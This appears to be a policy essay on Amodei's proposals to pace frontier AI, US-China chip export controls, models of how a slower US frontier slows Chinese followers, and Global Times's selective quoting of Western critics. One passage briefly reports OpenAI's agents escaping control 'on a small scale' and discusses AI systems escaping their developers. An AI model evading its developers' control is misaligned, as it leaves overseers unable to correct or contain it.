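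The charge of racing is no longer decisive, because several things have changed since September. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord has encouraged similar steps across the industry. By Parrack's account, OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. But those stops were mostly responses to problems, and they don't commit OpenAI to going slower once the problems are fixed.

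Amodei's November essay contains the clearest attempt to slow down on purpose. He proposes a law under which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve its future models until 60 to 90 days had passed. Anthropic is adopting a 14-day version as an experiment and is also delaying the main training run of one model by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a post for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time the waiting periods would add:

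| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days, required by law from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The six-week training delay adds only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because research continues during the delay. These figures are midpoints of very uncertain forecasts and rest on the generous assumption that the waiting period applies to every small improvement. Even so, Anthropic's voluntary measures use up a tiny part of a lead of four to nine months, and the company is still moving at very close to full speed.

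The forecasts also suggest that Congress could pass a law delaying the automation of AI research without waiting for a bigger lead. A two-month delay would use up half of a four-month lead and less than a quarter of a nine-month one.

It has moved faster on other parts of Amodei's plan:

| Part of the plan | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | at work in Anthropic; a White House accord encourages them elsewhere |
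| Limits on pace in democracies | no law; small voluntary measures at Anthropic |
| Coordination with China | a dialogue and an incident channel, but no agreement to slow down |
| No powerful chips for China | H200 sales allowed, stronger chips barred; bills before Congress |
| Curbs on remote access | licensing rule in force since 19 November |
| Curbs on distillation | official advisory, published four days before the essay |

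Amodei's November essay asks for three specific bills on chips and related technology: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. He also offers an early outline of possible legislation to slow American companies down. A Chinese critic can fairly say that Washington is putting the restrictions on China into force first and leaving its own restraint for later, although the time-buying argument needs both.

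Amodei has publicly asked for the slowdown and Trump has resisted it, so Amodei is not to blame for all of this. He and his Chinese critics agree that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but they disagree about what to do while American companies are still racing. Amodei thinks a Chinese lead would be so dangerous that denying China chips is worthwhile even without a slowdown. But anyone who supports chip controls only because they buy time for alignment is relying on a slowdown that has barely begun.

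### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

American politicians usually defend developing AI at full speed by saying that China is close behind. Parrack, who works at the research group Forethought, thinks compute is the more important American advantage. The American lead in research is only a few months, but the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this makes its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The speedup is roughly the square root of the compute ratio because additional researchers and experiments bring diminishing returns.

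On these figures, an American developer that had used up its lead could still match a Chinese one by spending 29% of its compute on research, and could put the rest into safety, security and serving customers. It could speed up again if China threatened to pull ahead. If this is right, Amodei's limit is too cautious, because the United States could slow down by more than its lead and recover. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) partly agrees with this optimism but argues that the United States should ensure that China restrains itself in return.

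Parrack's argument supports both sides of the dispute over chips. Export controls protect the compute advantage that makes slowing down feasible. But if the United States already has that advantage, its companies have less excuse for racing.

However, the figure of 1.9 does not match the recent past. If Chinese developers did all their own research at that disadvantage, they would fall nearly six months further behind every year. Instead, the gap has shrunk since the controls began, from 12–14 months to two or three by the Asia Society's estimate. Parrack expects compute to matter more as AI takes over research, so the figure may fit the future better than the past. Another likely reason for the mismatch is that Chinese developers don't have to discover everything themselves.

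### How a slower frontier slows the followers

A developer that is behind can distil the leader's models, read its papers and avoid the methods the leader tried and dropped. It also knows that a result is possible before spending money on it. This makes following cheaper than leading, but it also makes the follower's speed depend on the leader's. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies have less new work to follow.

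Suppose a fraction f of Chinese progress depends on new American progress. When American developers slow from full pace to a pace r, Chinese developers slow to

c = 1 − f(1 − r).

Putting this into the formula for the months gained before China draws level, L(1 − r)/(c − r), gives

L / (1 − f).

The outcome depends on how much of China's progress relies on following the United States. How much the United States slows down makes no difference, because the American pace cancels out.

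| Share of Chinese progress that depends on the US frontier (f) | Months gained with a 4-month lead | With a 6-month lead | With a 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| ¼ | 5.3 | 8 | 12 |
| ½ | 8 | 12 | 18 |
| ¾ | 16 | 24 | 36 |

Amodei's rule that democracies may slow only by the amount of their lead assumes that China would continue at the same speed. If China slows substantially too, the lead shrinks by less than the rule implies. For example, if the United States has a six-month lead and half of Chinese progress depends on the American frontier, the United States would gain a full year without denying China any more chips.

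The same reasoning makes the charge of racing more serious. If slowing the American frontier slows China, then speeding it up also speeds China up, and American companies' haste has caused some of the Chinese progress that alarms Washington. Amodei conceded the general point when he said that being ahead accelerates the field, though he was discussing Anthropic's influence on other companies, not on China.

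The effect has limits. As the followers get closer, they have less left to copy, so f should fall just when the lead is nearly gone. They can also keep learning from existing models, whatever happens at the frontier. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can erase most of it overnight through distillation or theft, and he counts the chance to improve security as another benefit of slowing down.

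Amodei's proposal to stop distillation also addresses part of this dependence. A complete ban would remove that share of China's progress at once, which is more than a slower frontier would do. But nobody has found a way to enforce one, and it would not stop Chinese engineers from noticing which American methods succeed. The size of f is unknown, and any estimate would have to separate copying from independent work that reaches the same result a few months later.

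### Asking for cooperation and containment at once

Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on telecoms and technology, told Global Times that Amodei contradicts himself by accepting that a worldwide slowdown needs China's cooperation while wanting to restrict China's chips, computing power and models so that the American lead grows. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society made a similar point in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. If Washington wants China's help on safety while restricting its access to compute, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

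The two demands are logically compatible. Governments often put pressure on a country while negotiating with it, which gives the other side a reason to settle. They normally lift the pressure once the other side agrees, but Amodei would keep export controls even then. In November he described his third step as pursuing coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he offers no chips in return for restraint.

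A deal would give Beijing a slower American AI industry. A government that fears American AI could value that highly, since it would lower the risk of both an accident and sudden American superiority. But because the restrictions would remain, China would probably be agreeing to stay behind, so Xin's complaint about locking in advantages applies fully here.

Restrictions can still make a deal more likely by making the alternative worse for China. They also make it harder for Beijing to believe American promises. Let t be the probability, in Beijing's eyes, that the United States would keep an agreement to slow down. Let K be the value to China of an agreement that the United States keeps, B the value of one that it breaks, and N the value of having no agreement. China should accept if

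tK + (1 − t)B > N.

For example, if K = 10, B = 2 and N = 6, China accepts when t is above 50%. If tighter controls reduce N to 5, China accepts when t is above 37.5%, so the pressure has helped. But if the same controls also lower t by more than 12.5 percentage points, the deal becomes less attractive than before. Whether Amodei's approach is coherent in practice depends on which effect is larger, and neither he nor Xiang offers a way to measure them.

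The evidence on trust is poor, but most of it points in the same direction. On 13 September a DeepSeek engineer, Liu Shengyu, published a blog post that spread widely in China. He wrote that he expected AI to take over his own speciality within about a year, but kept building it because other companies would do so even if he stopped. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race", he wrote. He was especially unwilling to see Anthropic control the most advanced AI, and compared that prospect to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Zhang, who translated the post, found the online comments overwhelmingly supportive. She reports that Chinese technologists, who used to think they shared their American colleagues' aims, are starting to attribute American behaviour to hostility towards China.

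Engineers like Liu would have to carry out any Chinese slowdown. He describes the race as destructive and says he takes part only because others do, so he might welcome a credible agreement. But his post suggests that he would not trust one that Anthropic had promoted.

Amodei's choice of words may have made this worse. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser argued that nobody should expect China to negotiate after Amodei had labelled it authoritarian and a grave danger. The adviser cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary increased public resistance to cooperating against common threats, but acknowledged that it had tested the public, not political leaders. The leaders seem to have been less affected. Xi and Trump had agreed to hold an AI dialogue before the essay appeared,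 and their governments still announced an incident channel later that month.

A wider American lead might also frighten Beijing into something worse than refusing to talk. Bauschard cites a 2025 report from FP Analytics which warned that, if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Bauschard also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then treating it as an obedient weapon when he discusses China. This criticism is less fair, because Amodei considers both the possibility that Chinese projects lose control of their systems and the possibility that they keep control and use them for domination.

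Trust would matter much less if Beijing could check for itself that American companies had slowed down. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to making any commitment on pace verifiable, and the evaluators now at Anthropic are a start, but Beijing would probably not rely on an American group such as METR. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the two governments use their AI dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter that also called for international coordination and asked the US government to help build the tools for pacing automated AI research.

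Lifland would deal with the contradiction by putting a pause and negotiations before any attempt to slow China down. He thinks an agreement with China is probably indispensable, because he does not believe alignment is only a year or two from being solved, and the American lead is much shorter than the time he thinks safety needs. He wants the United States to pause AI research first, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate as hard as it can. He would resume development and try to slow China down only if China still seemed determined to race, and even then he would develop AI as slowly as possible without losing to China.

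Amodei rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. If the United States paused and China did not, it would lose part of its lead. But a two-month trial pause would use up at most half of a four-month lead, and less if Chinese developers depend on advances at the American frontier. Washington could still tighten its export controls afterwards.

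## Western critics in Chinese media

Global Times backed up its Chinese critics of Amodei with Western ones. Its article of 14 September 2026 cited the BBC, *The Atlantic*, the Associated Press and the American investor Chamath Palihapitiya under the subheading "Wide criticism", and later cited Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face. Readers expect a defence of China from a Chinese state newspaper but not from an American investor, so quoting one makes the Chinese position look like something a neutral person might also think.

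### What the Western voices were discussing

The article's headline is about "China-targeted AI curbs", and its opening paragraph moves straight from Amodei's warnings about China to Western doubts about his intentions. Most of the Western critics were discussing something other than his plans for China, though a reader would naturally assume that they objected to those plans.

24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath reads Anthropic's AI safety case as a competitive moat play* (2026) reproduces Palihapitiya's post in full. He quoted Amodei's sentence about slowing the pace of AI, then added a sentence accusing Amodei of wanting to stop open source and concentrate economic and technological power in Anthropic. He was objecting to slowing down American AI, and he did not mention China or chips. Global Times took his sentence from the BBC and printed it without the Amodei line he was answering.

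Global Times wrote that *The Atlantic* had "raised similar questions", but the passage it quoted attributes those doubts to two other groups. In the passage, "the skeptics" see an elaborate marketing pitch, and "the accelerationists" see a ploy by established companies to keep others out. Global Times kept those attributions in the quotation. The quoted words don't show whether the writer agreed with either group.

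| Voice in the article | Subject of the remark | Bearing on the time-buying argument |
|---|---|---|
| Observers cited by the BBC | Amodei's motive for proposing a slowdown | none |
| Palihapitiya | slowdown, open source and Anthropic's power | none |
| Sceptics described by *The Atlantic* | safety warnings as marketing | if the danger is exaggerated, there is less need to buy time |
| Accelerationists described by *The Atlantic* | slowdown as a way to exclude competitors | they would not use a lead to slow down |
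| Associated Press | planned stock market listings | a possible motive for the warnings |
| Delangue | Chinese open-weight models | the American lead may be short |

The accelerationists are awkward allies for Beijing because they want American companies to develop AI as fast as possible, which Xin Qiang of Fudan University warned would push safety aside. In the same article, Liu Shaoshan said that people should take AI's long-term risks seriously, and the newspaper praised China's part in international safety work. These views are closer to Amodei's case for a slowdown than to the views of the people who dismiss it.

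Delangue's remarks address the dispute over China more directly. He told CNBC that China was winning the AI race with open-weight models and could catch up with American developers as soon as this year, while American companies were "building in silos". He presumably meant that China was winning in how widely people use its models, since saying it could catch up implies that it is behind in capability. Most independent estimates for 2026 still put China several months behind. Delangue also has an interest in openness, because developers use his company, Hugging Face, to share models.

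The newspaper quoted Amodei as describing China as having "by far the most advanced AI capabilities", which is misleading out of context. He was presumably comparing China with other authoritarian countries, since his third step was about cooperation with their governments. He can't have meant the most advanced in the world, because he wanted to widen America's lead.

### The supporters it left out

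The "Wide criticism" part of the Global Times article doesn't mention that OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's owner, Elon Musk, had said they agreed with Amodei. CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026) had reported this about 21 hours before the Global Times article came out. A reader who sees only the critics will think Amodei was much more isolated than he was.

The newspaper took from the Associated Press the detail that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing for possible stock market listings worth many hundreds of billions of dollars. PBS News carried the agency's story from the day of the essay as *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). Its headline and summary focused instead on Amodei's case for giving safety work time to catch up.

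The listings are still relevant to Amodei's motives. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic finished its first day of trading on 19 November with a market value of $1.75 trillion, after the largest public offering ever. The company now answers to shareholders who want profits. That day, Amodei compared its pace to driving. He told CNBC that the company had been going 60 miles an hour and could go 200, but might choose 90 and spend the rest of its capacity on building models properly. That slower option would still be 50% faster than its earlier pace.

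The stock market explanation fits OpenAI less well. On the day the Global Times article appeared, Randall (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*, reported that Altman had called a listing "ill-advised". If he had been talking up the danger to sell shares, he would probably have wanted a listing.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) gives a good answer to the wider accusation that AI companies invented the danger for profit. The article cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at leading AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Alexander adds that the heads of AI companies were giving the same warnings before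 they had companies. The survey is good evidence that the fear is widespread outside the industry, but not that withholding chips from China reduces the danger.

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups with an interest in unregulated AI are promoting the idea that safety warnings are a paid campaign. Johnston grants that well-funded groups also promote the warnings. A Chinese newspaper that repeats Silicon Valley's cynicism about Anthropic may therefore be passing on claims that serve rival business interests.

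The quotations move further from their original subject with each retelling. On 17 September the Russian state outlet Sputnik republished the Global Times text, including the Western quotations, as *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026). Palihapitiya's sentence about open source, first posted on social media, had passed through the BBC and the Global Times before it appeared in Sputnik under a headline about curbs on China.

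### Jensen Huang

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the best-known American critic of the chip controls themselves. In Taipei in May 2025, he called them "a failure". He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and that the controls had given Chinese companies the energy and government support to develop faster.

A smaller share is a failure for Nvidia, but the time-buying argument depends on the total compute that Chinese developers can get. Suppose China once bought 95 chips from Nvidia and 5 from Chinese companies. If it now buys 25 from each, Nvidia's share has dropped from 95% to 50% and Chinese production has grown fivefold, but China has half as many chips as before. So Huang's figures are compatible with controls that work. His claim that the controls helped Chinese chipmakers is the self-reliance argument, and the evidence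 on Huawei suggests that any such gain won't make up for the lost chips before 2030.

Nvidia's commercial interest is large. A few weeks earlier it had warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion, mainly for H20 chips it could no longer sell to China. Huang knows the Chinese market firsthand, so his account of what customers buy deserves attention, but he is a poor judge of whether losing those customers served the public. Nvidia's interests don't entirely conflict with Anthropic's, though. In September 2026, 24/7 Wall St. noted reports that Nvidia might invest in Anthropic.

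In June 2025, Huang had also accused Amodei of believing that AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Palihapitiya makes nearly the same charge in his post. Amodei rejected the accusation and called the debate over open source, which Huang champions, a "red herring", according to Fortune (2025). He argued that large language models are opaque even to people who have the weights, so releasing the weights does not make development open the way publishing ordinary software does.

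In August 2026, Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* translated into Chinese a profile of Amodei from The Information, an American technology news site. According to the translation, Nvidia's Huang and the heads of Palantir, Microsoft and Meta have all criticised Amodei directly or indirectly. They thought he had too much power, was too gloomy about AI's risks, or exaggerated the dangers of open-source models. The passage mentions that open models compete with Anthropic's closed ones but not that Nvidia sells the chips open models run on, so readers learn about Anthropic's interest in the argument but not Nvidia's.

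A day later, 新智元 (AI Era) published a more dramatic version of the same profile, *硅谷万亿AI帝国CEO，竟是双面“末日教主”！* (2026). The publisher called Amodei a two-sided "doomsday cult leader" in this August headline, after describing him as "gentle and elegant" in January.

| Detail | Z Finance's translation | 新智元's retelling |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei is more like a religious leader than a chief executive | one investor's comment | almost a consensus among investors |
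| Anthropic's World Cup advertisement, with gravestones | people must ask "hard questions" about AI | a hint that AI could kill everyone |

These changes probably have more to do with attracting readers than with Beijing's policy, since the retelling is a celebrity story that contains little about chips. Chinese readers can still come away thinking that Americans close to Amodei regard him as a fanatic, and that belief will make his warnings easier to dismiss.

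### Critics with no chips to sell

Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University and does not sell chips or models. His newsletter, ChinAI, usually translates Chinese writing on AI, but in late May 2026 he used it to criticize Anthropic's *2028* paper. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* challenges seven of the paper's assumptions, and several of the challenges apply directly to the case for chip controls.

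Ding doubts that the next two years will decide the contest. He has worked on AI governance since 2017 and has heard all along that human-level AI was two years away. His research on more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies found that they took decades to spread through economies and armies. Electricity, for instance, changed armies gradually, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, he argues, the drawbacks of the controls matter more, because China will have time to build its own high-end chip industry and suppliers to reorganize so that future controls cannot reach them.

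This is a strong objection to Anthropic's military argument, since an army has to reorganise before it can use a new technology well. It is weaker against the time-buying argument, because an AI system that escapes its developer's control can do damage before the economy has adapted to it. OpenAI's agents showed this on a small scale that summer. A reader of Ding's newsletter also complained that Ding had not seriously considered the possibility of very rapid improvement.

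In a footnote, Ding writes that he is "not convinced" a large American lead makes AI safer. He quotes a paper by Armstrong and colleagues on AI races, in which adding teams to a race makes matters worse when their capability is low but can help when it is higher. That result concerns the number of competitors and does not address what happens when one of two competitors gets further ahead, which is what chip controls are meant to achieve.

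Ding's more useful point is that tighter controls would undermine cooperation on verification. Chips might one day carry features that let outsiders check how a data centre uses them, but features built into American chips can't help check a Chinese data centre without American chips. Ding grants that the controls might be justified despite this drawback, but wants their supporters to acknowledge it.

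The London think tank Chatham House criticised the controls from another direction. In *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, published on 30 April 2026, it argued that export controls alone would largely fail to slow China or give the United States more time. It blamed smuggling, weak enforcement and a focus on hardware that it thinks AI has outgrown. DeepSeek's founder would disagree about hardware, since he reportedly attributes every American advantage to computing power. Chatham House's criticism of controls "alone" leaves room for them as one measure among several. It was also considering time for the United States to advance its own AI, so its criticism addresses the first two premises of the time-buying argument but not alignment.

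The "Wide criticism" part of the Global Times article does not include Ding or Chatham House, although both had published months earlier and had more to say about chips than Palihapitiya did. The newspaper may simply have preferred reactions to Amodei's essay because the essay was in the news. Ding would also have been an awkward source for a Chinese state newspaper. He thinks people should worry about AI's effect on surveillance, and he rejects Anthropic's fear of Chinese dominance partly because he thinks China is bad at putting technology to use. He notes that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate and that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology between civilian and military industry.

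### What a quotation can prove

Critical quotations are easy to find, so having some says very little about how common the criticism is. Suppose an editor looks through 200 prominent Western commentators, of whom only 5% share the newspaper's view. If each has an independent 5% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least four do is

1 − Σ C(200, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 99%,

where the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and 3. If 60% agreed, the chance would be almost exactly 100%. An article with four sympathetic Westerners in it therefore looks much the same whether their opinion is rare or popular in the West. Even a popular opinion could be wrong.

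American supporters of the controls likewise quote Chinese sources to support their case, as Anthropic did when it quoted Chinese executives on the shortage of chips. Although Anthropic also chose which executives to quote, its quotations are better evidence than most of those in Global Times, because an executive knows whether the company has enough chips, while Palihapitiya can only guess at Amodei's motives.

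Only one of Global Times's Western sources, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, was speaking about something he knew directly. The newspaper quoted him as saying that keeping the American lead over China in AI was critical. Because Bessent leads the American side of the AI talks, his words are evidence of why Washington wants the lead. They are stronger evidence than anything the newspaper took from Amodei's Western critics for the Chinese charge that Washington values its lead for its own sake.
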